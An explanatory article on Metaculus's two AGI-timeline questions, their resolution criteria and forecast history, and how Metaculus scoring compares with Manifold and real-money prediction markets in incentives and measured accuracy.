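# Metaculus and prediction markets on when AGI will arrive

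## Metaculus and its questions on when AGI will arrive

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events such as elections, epidemics and wars, and earn points and rank for accuracy. The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright founded it in 2015, and it now operates as a public-benefit corporation. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) among its most-cited topics. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Metaculus has two main questions about when AGI will arrive, each with its own definition of the term.

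Metaculus asks users directly for their probabilities and pools the answers instead of having them trade, according to its help pages. Forecasters don't place bets; they compete for places on yearly leaderboards, for medals and, in tournaments, for cash prizes. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and onlookers read the price as a probability. Traders stake the site's own currency on play-money markets such as Manifold, and cash on real-money markets such as Kalshi or Polymarket.

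### From many forecasts to one date

Forecasters answer Metaculus's questions on when AGI will arrive by spreading probability over a range of dates. They use sliders to place up to five bell-shaped curves and set each one's weight, so someone who expects AGI either very soon or not for decades can make a forecast with two peaks. If the question has an open upper bound, forecasters can also put some probability beyond the last date on the axis.

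The site then marks the dates of the lower quartile, median and upper quartile on the curve. A quarter of the probability lies before the lower quartile, half before the median, and three quarters before the upper quartile, so the middle half lies between the two quartiles.

Metaculus's headline figure, the Community Prediction, is a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. It responds quickly when opinion shifts, but a single extreme forecast barely moves it. Metaculus hides the figure for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts don't anchor the rest. It excludes bots' forecasts by default. Until November 2024, the site also ran the Metaculus Prediction, an aggregate that gave more weight to users with better records.

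Quoting only the median leaves out much of the forecast. *Metaculus and medians* makes this complaint about a question on monkeypox infections, where the headline figure was 248,000 cases but the same pooled forecast gave a 10% chance of at least 4.95 million. The AGI forecasts also have a long tail. In mid-2026, the median for the harder AGI question was November 2030, with the lower quartile less than three years earlier and the upper quartile almost six years later.

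### What would count as AGI

Metaculus settles each question by its resolution criteria, written conditions that the site likens to a legal contract. The easier of the two AGI questions, the Weak AGI question, opened on 18 January 2020. Its author, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, wanted a bar well short of full human ability. In the wording of March 2023, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces, one system has to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

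- Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize. In that contest judges exchanged typed messages with people and programs and tried to tell them apart. No program ever won the medal.
- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the Winogrande collection. These are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can settle: if a trophy won't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, "it" has to be the trophy.
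- Match the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test. The system must work from images of the exam pages and have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training.
- Learn the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", meaning it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report on its progress during the game. This requirement excludes four specialised programs packaged as one system.

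Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) is the harder question, the General AI question. It opened on 23 August 2020, with tasks that at least some humans can do. Manifold's mirror of the question, a play-money market that settles on the same terms, carries the criteria in full:

- Pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test, in which the participants can send text, images and audio and the judges have instructions to ask hard questions and unmask the machine. One success in a well-designed test is enough.
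- Given suitable robot hardware and written instructions, assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, without help.
- Average at least 90% on the question-answering benchmark of Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, better known as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a benchmark of programming tasks, on a single attempt each. Generating many answers and picking the best does not count.

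This question also has a "unified" clause. Metaculus has changed the question's terms at least once. Manifold's text also requires at least 75% on every MMLU subject, while the February 2026 text in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* omits that minimum and keeps only the 90% average. The change probably matters little for the date, but hundreds of people had already made forecasts, and Metaculus warns that changing the meaning of an open question can hurt some forecasters' scores.

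Both questions can resolve on a public demonstration or on a credible statement by developers that an existing system meets the criteria. If there is a dispute over weak AGI, the question's author chooses two AI experts and the three of them vote. A similar committee can rule on general AI. Each question resolves to the date when someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, so in principle a committee could decide in 2027 that weakly general AI had arrived in 2025.

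### How the medians have moved

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a 2023 news report, gives the early figures in the table. The later figures come from Metaculus's own pages at various dates, with the range containing the middle half of the probability in brackets where known.

| Reading | Weak AGI median | General AI median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
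| Early 2020 | about 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
| About a year before The Decoder's report | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| First half of 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Early 2025 | 11 December 2026 (September 2025 to October 2029) | 4 April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) | Metaculus, Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) | Anthony |
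| July 2026, possibly October | 3 September 2027 (23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) | Metaculus |
| Early December 2026 | no reading | 15 April 2030 | Metaculus |

The forecasts varied more in the early years than the table suggests. The 2050 figure comes from when the question had only about 20 forecasters. Commenters on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) said the weak AGI median had dropped to 2032 by the second half of 2020 and climbed back to 2047 by October 2021. The decline therefore looks large when measured from 2050 or 2047, but compared with late 2020, the median was hardly any lower until the end of 2022.

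After 2023, the two median dates stopped getting earlier so quickly. In early 2025, forecasters expected general AI in April 2030. By that October they expected it in mid-2033, but their forecast has since returned to within two weeks of the early 2025 date. The time left until the forecast date has fallen from about five years to a little over three, nearly all of it because time has passed.

In July 2025, Metaculus's median forecast for weak AGI was 2 May 2027, with a 25% probability that it would arrive before the end of 2025. The question was still unresolved at the end of January 2026, the month that had been the median forecast in 2023. During 2026, the median moved as late as June 2028, then back to September 2027. The question was still open at that last reading.

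### The attention of 2022 and 2023

People outside Metaculus first noticed a fall in its AGI forecasts in April 2022. On 12 April, Chris Leong reported that the median forecast for weak AGI had dropped six years, to 2036. Leong attributed the drop to recent papers and saw it as a reason to prepare for short timelines, for instance by speeding up research on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

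Within a week the median was at 2033. In *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander listed three releases that coincided with the drop: OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model and paper suggesting that developers could train better systems with the same computing power. Alexander was not convinced that these releases explained the drop, because forecasters had cut their estimate of the time remaining until AGI by about half on news that seemed no bigger than four or five other advances of the previous decade.

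Alexander's other explanation was that forecasters may have been influencing one another. Many of the AI forecasters on Metaculus read LessWrong, a forum where concern about AI is high, and early that month the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had posted a despairing essay there about humanity's chances. The result could be an "information cascade", in which people become alarmed because others are and add little evidence of their own.

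In the comments on Leong's post, Basil Halperin counted 354 forecasters on the question, up from 284 a month earlier, and asked whether existing forecasters had changed their minds or newcomers with shorter timelines had joined. The Community Prediction gives recent forecasts more weight, so a rush of newcomers can move it by more than their share of the headcount, even if no earlier forecaster updates. Another commenter estimated that about 60 newcomers had joined in a few days and could not tell whether the change reflected thoughtful updating or panic. Nobody in the thread separated the newcomers' forecasts from those of earlier forecasters, so Halperin's question went unanswered.

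Nine days after ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, the median Metaculus forecast for weak AGI was 30 October 2027, according to *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022), a post on the blog New Savanna. The blogger had been recording the figure since April. The title is a joke at the expense of forecasters who expect AGI to destroy humanity soon after it arrives.

Ten days after GPT-4's release in March 2023, Leong (2023) asked in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* whether the forecasts might be the "fire alarm" for AGI that Yudkowsky had said would never sound. The LessWrong commenter Ben Pace replied that they obviously were not, since most governments did not know that Metaculus existed. Around the same time, The Decoder wrote that progress in language models had probably caused the shift in forecasts, and pointed to the Microsoft researchers who had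 seen a "glimpse of AGI" in GPT-4.

Some readers extrapolated from the medians. Under Leong's 2023 post, a commenter called Gabe M fitted a straight line to the general AI forecasts. The predicted date was moving earlier by 5.5 years per calendar year, and would meet the actual date on 9 October 2025. A fit to the data from 2022 onwards moved the meeting point up to 31 October 2023. Both dates have passed, and the question is still open. The pseudonymous writer gwern noticed in the same plot that the forecasts had drifted later throughout 2021, a year of strong results in deep learning, and began moving earlier in about December, before any of the releases that people were crediting. Another commenter thought the data too noisy to date the turn to a month. Either way, the idea that each model release takes some years off the forecast fits 2022 and 2023 only loosely.

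### Do the questions measure AGI?

The Decoder promised "human-like AI by 2026" in its headline and described the SAT and the Atari game only in the article itself. Ryan Carey had already objected in a comment on Leong's 2022 post that the criteria amounted to one system doing four tasks that AI had almost mastered, and that such a system could not automate all human work. David Mathers, commenting on a copy of Leong's second post, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, objected that nothing in the definitions was inherently transformative. Leong had conceded in a footnote that the criteria weren't quite what people usually mean by AGI, but thought that a competition needs some objective test.

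All the tasks are short, apart from the game and the model car, so a system might pass every one and still be unable to carry out a project lasting several weeks. Conversely, an AI that could do every desk job in the economy would fail the General AI question if it couldn't assemble the model Ferrari. A capable system could also fail the Turing tests because companies train their chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. If a judge asks for a chemical weapon recipe and gets a polite lecture, the judge can probably tell that the reply came from an AI. A company could presumably build a system without that habit, but it would have to choose to do so.

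A more serious concern is that forecasters may respond to the word "AGI" without reading the detailed resolution criteria. No survey has established how many read them, but a third Metaculus question provides some indirect evidence. It asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). In March 2023 the median answer was 42.6 months, or about three and a half years. In a comment on Leong's post, Christopher King pointed out that this was inconsistent with the roughly eight-year gap between the forecasts for weak AGI and general AI, since superintelligence should not come before general AI.

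The gap has narrowed but not closed. Metaculus' mid-2026 figures put superintelligence 28.1 months after weak AGI, and general AI 38 months after weak AGI. Medians of separate forecasts need not add up exactly, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,800 for weak AGI. But if forecasters had worked strictly from the written definitions, they probably would not have been off by a factor of two in 2023.

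In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes widely on AI, argued on X that AI had met three of the four weak AGI criteria, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. The argument came up again in March, when Mollick cited a post by Stefan Schubert, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026).

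The tally doesn't strictly satisfy the question, because it credits three different models and the criteria require one. This objection is fairly weak, since later models can generally do what earlier ones did. A stronger objection concerns the Turing test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this was the hardest of the four criteria, because it is the only one with an opponent and a system has to pass it "reliably".

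If Mollick is right about the other three criteria, the date of "weakly general AI" now depends on performance in a video game from 1984, and partly on whether any laboratory chooses to run the test. In mid-2026 the median forecast was still more than a year away, which is hard to interpret as a judgement about how general AI has become.

The argument for the criteria is that forecasts could not be checked without them. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), illustrates this with a forecast from outside Metaculus. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual *State of AI Report* with predictions for the coming year, and marks them the year after. Benaich marked the previous year's ten predictions as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The last of the nine predictions in the October 2026 edition is "AGI 2027", with no definition,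 and Lee asks what anyone will mark it against. Lee contrasts it with LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP's definition requires AI to beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost, and the panel's median date is 2050. This definition partly explains why LEAP's date is twenty years later than Metaculus's.

Other forecasters have found the Metaculus criteria good enough to reuse. The question on advanced AI in the XPT, a forecasting tournament on existential risks, shares some of them, so *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* can place it between the two Metaculus questions in difficulty. This seems the right defence of the criteria, and Mollick's argument rather supports it, since people can dispute which criteria AI has met only because someone wrote them down in 2020.

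Written criteria can still fail to settle a question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) was still complaining in November 2026 that resolution criteria on prediction markets and Metaculus trip people up. The Weak AGI question relies on the Loebner Prize, a contest that has lapsed. Another Metaculus question about the contest, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), drew five forecasters, closed in March 2025 and resolved as "Ambiguous", the label Metaculus uses when it can't establish what happened. Metaculus gives no scores for ambiguous questions.

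## Scoring forecasts or taking bets

When a Metaculus question resolves, the site scores everyone who forecast on it, based on the probability they gave to what happened. Traders on Manifold or Kalshi get a payout or lose their stake. Both approaches give people a reason to reveal what they believe, but the systems differ in whom they encourage to take part, how hard those people try, and how far one person can move the resulting forecast.

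### How Metaculus keeps score

The obvious way to score a forecast, awarding the probability it gave to the actual outcome, rewards exaggeration. Under this rule, a forecast of 80% earns 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of someone who knows that a fair die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six. They would average 0.72 by forecasting 17%, but 0.80 by forecasting 5%.

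A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. Metaculus uses the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, a forecast of 17% scores −0.45 on average, which is better than 5% (−0.54) or 30% (−0.50).

If someone believes that an event has probability q and reports p, their expected score is q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The slope of that expression with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below q, zero when they are equal and negative when p is above q. The expected score is therefore highest when they report q, whatever q is.

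On yes/no questions the log score is never above zero, which confused users, so Metaculus rescales it. The Baseline score compares a forecaster with someone who knows nothing and gives every outcome the same chance. For a yes/no question it is 100 × log2(p/0.5), where p is the probability given to what happened. Here is what someone who believes 70% can expect:

| Reported probability | Score if yes | Score if no | Expected score |
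|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +26 | −32 | +9 |
| 70% | +49 | −74 | +12 |
| 80% | +68 | −132 | +8 |
| 90% | +85 | −232 | −10 |
| 99% | +99 | −564 | −100 |

Being off by ten percentage points lowers a score only slightly, but the penalty for overconfidence grows quickly. Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits the worst possible score to −897.

For questions about dates, such as those on AGI, the formula uses the height of the forecaster's curve at the date the event happens. A curve twice as high there as a flat one scores about +35, and a curve half as high scores about −35. If the event happens after the last date on the axis, Metaculus scores only the probability the forecaster gave to it happening that late.

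The Peer score compares forecasters with one another. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. Suppose three people say 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Their Peer scores are −55, +6 and +49. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero.

Metaculus averages both scores over the whole period a question is scheduled to be open. A forecast stands until the forecaster changes it, and the time before a person's first forecast counts as zero. In one of the site's examples, someone skips the first day of a five-day question, forecasts 40% on the second day and 70% on the third, leaves it unchanged on the fourth, and raises it to 80% on the fifth. The event happens, so the daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27.

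If an event happens early, the remaining days also count as zero. This may seem ungenerous to people who were right, but it removes an incentive to exaggerate the chance of an early event. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of an employee who has a 20% chance of being fired at a review this week and, after surviving that, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% from then on. If scoring stopped on the day of the firing, a forecaster would earn +36 on average with the honest forecast and +68 by saying 99% this week. When the remaining days count as zero, the honest forecast earns +56 on average and the exaggerated one +48. The AGI questions have the same asymmetry, because AGI can arrive early but nothing can show early that it will never arrive.

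Because scores are averaged over time, forecasters also have to keep updating their forecasts, which is a lot of work when a question stays open for decades. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, complained that someone can give exactly the right probability, leave, and then lose points as news makes the forecast out of date.

### Why Metaculus doesn't take bets

Metaculus tells users that it "has some similarities to a prediction market, but ultimately is not one". It also contrasts itself with Kalshi, and encourages forecasters to explain their reasoning in the comments so that others can learn from it and decision-makers can see why the crowd expects something. A trader in a prediction market who has a good argument has a reason to keep it private, at least until after buying.

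Forecasters also need no capital. A trader with opinions on fifty questions has to divide a limited sum among them, while a Metaculus user with enough time can answer all fifty. Wealth gives nobody extra influence over the Community Prediction, because each person has one forecast. Forecasters can give a full probability distribution over possible dates, whereas a market contract on whether AGI will arrive before 2030 gives only one probability, and it takes a series of such contracts to trace out the distribution.

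In *A primer on the Metaculus scoring rule*, Aguirre (2021) took pride in the site's open reporting of every forecast's accuracy. Alexander suggested that, for questions that resolve too far in the future to reward anyone, Metaculus could use these records to find who had been right most often about the near future and ask those people about the far future. The now-retired Metaculus Prediction did something like this.

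*First Impressions of Metaculus*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, reports that Metaculus worked much better than the blogger expected. The blogger had thought markets were the better approach to amateur forecasting and had been 70% sure of disliking Metaculus.

### What stakes are for

The creator of a Manifold market chooses a starting probability and puts up some of the site's play money. At a price of 30%, a "yes" share costs 0.30 and pays 1 if the event happens, so anyone who believes the chance is 40% expects to gain 0.10 per share by buying. Buying "yes" raises the price and buying "no" lowers it, with larger purchases moving it further. Alexander's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) describes a market that gave a wrestler with no political experience a 9% chance of becoming US president. A new user could have lowered the price to 2% by spending the entire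 starting allowance of 1,000 on "no".

Supporters of betting value this power to move the price. A careless forecaster on Metaculus loses points, while a careless trader loses money that could have been used elsewhere. Traders can bet a lot when they know something, and bet a little or stay out when they are unsure. Anyone who spots a wrong price can also profit by correcting it. On Metaculus, one well-informed outlier may earn an excellent Peer score but will hardly shift the median. Alexander largely accepts this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ*, where he advises people who can't tell which experts to trust to rely on a prediction market instead.

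Some Metaculus users wish they could show their confidence through the size of a bet. When one raised this in 2023, Christian Williams of Metaculus replied that the team was considering letting people exclude individual forecasts from their Peer scores. That would let users avoid a penalty on forecasts they were unsure about, but it wouldn't let them give extra weight to any others.

A prediction market needs a profit motive strong enough to make traders correct wrong prices. Alexander opened Manifold markets on whether his reviews of six books would get more than 125 likes if he wrote them. Only 44% of his reviews had passed that mark, yet traders priced all six above 44%, some far above. He guessed that readers were buying "yes" to vote for books they wanted him to review. To correct the prices, traders would have had to tie up play money for as long as a year, for a small gain, in markets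 that might never pay out. Alexander thought Metaculus would do better, since a forecast on one question doesn't use up anything a forecaster needs for another.

### The 2021 dispute over points

Until late 2023, Metaculus ranked people by a different formula, called points. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2021), in *Covid 2/11*, described joining the site because its 90% forecast on authorisation of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine seemed "crazy low". The points offered didn't resemble betting odds, and a second question looked worse. Mowshowitz decided that the points didn't matter and that he would probably stop using Metaculus.

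Ross Rheingans-Yoo then wrote up the problem at length. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, everyone in the argument agreed that the rule was proper. The objection was that a proper rule only gives people a reason to report their true probability once they have decided to answer a question. It doesn't guide their choice of whether to answer or how much work to put in. On some questions forecasters could earn points whatever the outcome, so someone who spent a second on each of a thousand questions would outscore someone who spent an hour on one. On a real-money market such as PredictIt, the faster forecaster would lose a lot of money.

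The free points came from how the formula combined two parts. One part compared the forecast with 50%, much as the Baseline score does now. The other was a set of notional bets against every other forecaster, and its weight grew with the number of forecasters until it equalled the first part's at 210. A forecaster in the middle of a divided crowd beat the people who were badly wrong by more than they lost to the people who were right, so they could gain points from the bets whatever happened.

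Alexander's claim that people could gain points on many questions even if they were "maximally wrong" was too strong. A commenter calculated the scores for one question where the community forecast was 45%. Copying the community earned points either way, 1 if the event happened and 29 if it didn't. Saying 50% also earned points either way, 13 or 18. But saying 99% and being wrong lost 351.

Aguirre replied for Metaculus later that month. He argued that more forecasts make the site more useful, and that a rule that gives out slightly more points than it takes away encourages people to make them. Accurate forecasters would still earn far more. Alexander added that someone who only wants easy points does best by copying the existing forecast, which doesn't change it. Copying does make the crowd look more certain than it is, a problem Metaculus was working on.

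This defence is weakest when news arrives. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that people who copy a forecast to save effort are unlikely to come back and change it, so their old numbers slow the crowd forecast's response to the news. The extra weight on recent forecasts reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Other readers thought the critics were asking for the wrong thing. A frequent Metaculus forecaster argued that the site exists to pool information, which is a separate goal from ranking individuals perfectly. This reader said that people who try to improve forecasting usually complain that hardly anyone makes numerical forecasts, so it makes sense to reward people for making them. Under Mowshowitz's post, someone involved with both Metaculus and Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts, noted that Good Judgment also pays its forecasters partly for taking part.

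Another reader asked why Metaculus didn't attract forecasters with an automated market maker based on the log score, which would not have required free points. A sponsor can fund such a market maker, and the sponsor's possible loss has a fixed limit. A trader who moves the price from q to p earns an amount proportional to ln(p/q) if the event happens, and to ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't. A trader who copies the current price leaves it unchanged and earns nothing.

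Alexander was left "a bit reassured" about the forecasts but less keen to compete. A year later, he sorted scoring systems by whether they reward absolute accuracy, meaning closeness to the truth, or relative accuracy, meaning doing better than other people. He wrote that nobody can reward absolute accuracy alone, because forecasters would get rich by predicting that the sun will rise tomorrow. Manifold and the real-money markets reward only relative accuracy. Metaculus points rewarded both, so even the first person to answer a question had something to gain.

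Alexander illustrated this with two imaginary forecasters. Susan researches each question for an hour and is always right. Randy guesses in ten seconds, so he answers 360 questions in the time Susan answers one. On a Metaculus question about a Russian invasion of Ukraine, a lazy forecast earned about 50 points and a perfect one about 200. With unlimited questions, Randy would earn 90 times as many points as Susan. Alexander admitted that the leaderboard was still full of people he knew to be excellent forecasters, probably because nobody bothered to play like Randy.

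I think the critics are right about the leaderboard, but I'm less sure they're right about the forecasts, which are what most people quote. Effort still matters to a forecast, though, and two proper rules can reward it differently. In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021) worked out how strongly each proper rule encourages an expert to refine an estimate, and found the single rule that does so best. So pointing out that a rule is proper doesn't answer Rheingans-Yoo's objection.

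### What the later scores changed

In November 2023 Metaculus replaced points with Baseline and Peer scores and gave each its own leaderboard. The Peer leaderboard ranks people by their average score, which suits those who research a few questions deeply, because forecasting on more questions does not in itself raise an average. The Baseline leaderboard adds up scores, so more good forecasts bring a higher total, a feature of the old points system that Metaculus deliberately kept.

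No forecast guarantees a positive Baseline score, since any forecast other than 50% loses points if the outcome goes the other way. Forecasting on more questions still raises a forecaster's total on average, because the mean Baseline score across all resolved questions was +13 when Metaculus introduced the system. Williams conceded that someone who always copied the Community Prediction would get a high Baseline total. Metaculus makes this harder by hiding the Community Prediction when a question opens, and he said the team would act if copying became a problem.

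The Peer score still has the quirk that produced the free points. If one person forecasts 20%, another 80% and a third 50%, the third gets +22 whether or not the event happens. But those points now come from the other two forecasters, because the scores have to add up to zero.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021) argued in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that cash prizes in Metaculus tournaments gave people a reason to distort their forecasts, because only the top few places won money and a bold gamble was more likely to reach them than an honest forecast. Contestants also had a reason to keep useful information to themselves. Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided the prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total Peer score, with nothing for negative totals. A forecaster with twice another's score still wins four times as much, but people no longer have to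 finish near the top to win something. Metaculus considers the method essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions.

The new formula does less to discourage secrecy. Contestants who post helpful arguments lower their own Peer scores by improving rivals' forecasts, which is hard to reconcile with Metaculus's claim that shared reasoning is one of its advantages over a market.

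### Manifold and engagement

Manifold's critics say its design puts engagement ahead of accuracy. A play-money market should work because people who have been right accumulate currency, which gives their opinions more weight. In 2024, however, Manifold users could also earn currency by asking popular questions, by winning bets on "whalebait" (markets whose outcome depends on how the richest users spend), or by betting that they would finish a personal task and then finishing it. Many markets stayed open after the answer was public, so whoever read the news first profited. Manifold also sells its currency, which gives the company a reason to keep bad forecasters playing.

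Some of this can be defended. Betting on inside knowledge may make a price more accurate, even if it is unfair to everyone else. Manifold also stopped users from betting below 1% or above 99%, which reduced the profit from answers that were already known. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argued that Manifold's rankings were a better guide to skill than Metaculus points, because they were based on trading profit and nobody could buy a place. Aguirre argued that a forecasting site needs forecasters, and that people are more likely to take part if they enjoy it. The same argument could apply to Manifold.

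Alexander wondered whether people traded on the markets only because they enjoyed it. The creator's opening stake should attract traders by giving them something to win, but creators often know more about their question than anyone else, particularly when it concerns their own lives. People on Manifold bet against them anyway, though a sensible trader would be wary of doing so.

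## How accurate each has been on resolved questions

Neither AGI question has resolved, so nobody can score those forecasts yet. Evidence about how far to trust them has to come from other questions, most of which resolved within a year or two.

Most studies of these questions use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who always gives 70% to the outcome that occurs scores 0.09.

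### Metaculus's track-record page

Metaculus has a public page with a plot of its scores on resolved questions and a calibration chart. If forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. In 2023, visitors could filter the questions by category and resolution date, switch between the Community Prediction and the Metaculus Prediction, and choose the moment at which to score each forecast.

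The Community Prediction's Brier score depends heavily on when forecasts are scored. One reader looked it up and found 0.092, where an earlier analysis had reported 0.126. By default, the page scored each forecast as it stood when the question resolved, and by then the answer is often nearly public. The analysis had averaged the score over the whole time each question was open. With that setting and the original cut-off date, the page still gave 0.126. The cut-off date matters too. With the default setting, a cut-off in March 2021 instead of March 2023 gave 0.124.

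For a forecast about the distant future, the useful score is the one from long before resolution. These were the average Brier scores on the page in 2023:

| Time before resolution | All questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | AI questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,710 | 0.092 | 0.087 | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 0.106 | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
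| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 0.109 | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 0.111 | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 0.104 | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | 0.182 | none | – | – |

The rows cover different questions, because only a long-running question has a forecast from three years before it resolved. Long-running questions also resolved "yes" somewhat less often, which makes a good score easier to get. Even so, the Community Prediction did worse than a constant forecast of 50% on AI questions a year ahead and on all questions five years ahead. Those results come from only 13 and 8 questions respectively, so they are weak evidence that the forecasts were bad.

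### Metaculus against the markets

The most direct comparison with Manifold uses 64 yes/no questions that a bot had copied there from Metaculus. In *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* (2023), a Metaculus employee scored both sites over the same dates. The Community Prediction averaged 0.084 and Manifold's price 0.107 (lower is better), and Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64 questions. The gap is fairly small, equivalent to always giving the right answer a 71% probability rather than 67%. But it was consistent, with Metaculus ahead in all 100,000 random samples of 64 questions that the employee drew from the set, with repeats allowed.

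That test treats the questions as independent, although many were about the war in Ukraine. All of them were questions that Metaculus users had already found interesting. Metaculus also had many more forecasters on them, and some of the Manifold markets had gone stale.

A Manifold user replied that some of these markets had probably attracted fewer than ten trades, and that prices there improve a lot with more trading. There is little evidence that more trading helps. Among the 64 questions, Manifold was not clearly more accurate on those with more forecasts. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that the markets with the most trading were no more accurate than the others, and were less accurate early on. It also found that Manifold traders lean towards "yes". Early prices were about 8 percentage points too high on average, and the bias shrank to about 1 point as resolution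 approached.

In January 2023, about 3,300 of Scott Alexander's readers entered his yearly forecasting contest. They gave probabilities for fifty events of the coming year, with at most five minutes' research on each. Metaculus and Manifold opened the same questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024), Metaculus would have finished in the 99.5th percentile, the average of all contestants' answers in the 95th, and Manifold in the 89th. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, was in the 70th.

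Manifold's result puzzled Alexander, who asked for someone to double-check it. Its markets had about 150 traders on average, yet the median of 150 random contestants would have done better. Luck can affect scores a lot on fifty questions from a single year. For example, the previous year's winners who entered again averaged the 88th percentile. Metaculus's result may not carry over to the AGI forecasts that people quote today, because those come from the Community Prediction. Alexander describes Metaculus's entry as weighted by past performance, which matches the retired Metaculus Prediction.

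The broadest comparison for real-money markets is *Calibration City*, a project by the pseudonymous developer wasabipesto that groups equivalent questions from Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus and grades the sites against one another. By 2025 it had linked 931 markets. Kalshi led overall by a few percent, but Metaculus was best on science, and Kalshi and Polymarket were good at sports. One month before closing, the average Brier score across the sites was about 0.09. If the sites differ by only a few percent overall, the choice of site matters less than the subject of the question and how long it will take to resolve.

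Polymarket's chief executive has called the site "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now". Karvetski, in *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, compared Polymarket's forecasts of 25 recent central bank decisions on interest rates with those of a panel of professional superforecasters. The panel's average score was 0.102 and Polymarket's was 0.126 (lower is better), and the panel scored better on 76% of days. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells the panel's forecasts. The test does not directly measure the accuracy of Metaculus, where anyone can join.

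Prediction markets may not need real money to be accurate. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) covers 1,141 markets that Hypermind, a play-money site, had run since 2014. This is the company's own report, and the three sites' questions were not the same, so their difficulty may have differed.

### The randomised experiment

People choose which of these sites to use, so a site might score well because it attracts better forecasters. The Good Judgment Project, a research team funded by US intelligence agencies, avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to forecasting methods. Pavel Atanasov, Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues describe the experiment in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). Over two seasons, more than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events. Some traded in a prediction market and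 competed on earnings. Others stated probabilities in "prediction polls", alone or in teams, and competed on Brier scores.

The market beat the simple average of the polls in both seasons. The team polls beat the market only after the researchers had processed the answers in three ways:

- They gave older forecasts less weight.
- They gave more weight to people with better records.
- They recalibrated the result, adjusting the pooled probabilities to correct for systematic error. Pooled forecasts are often too cautious, so this can mean moving them closer to 0 or 100%.

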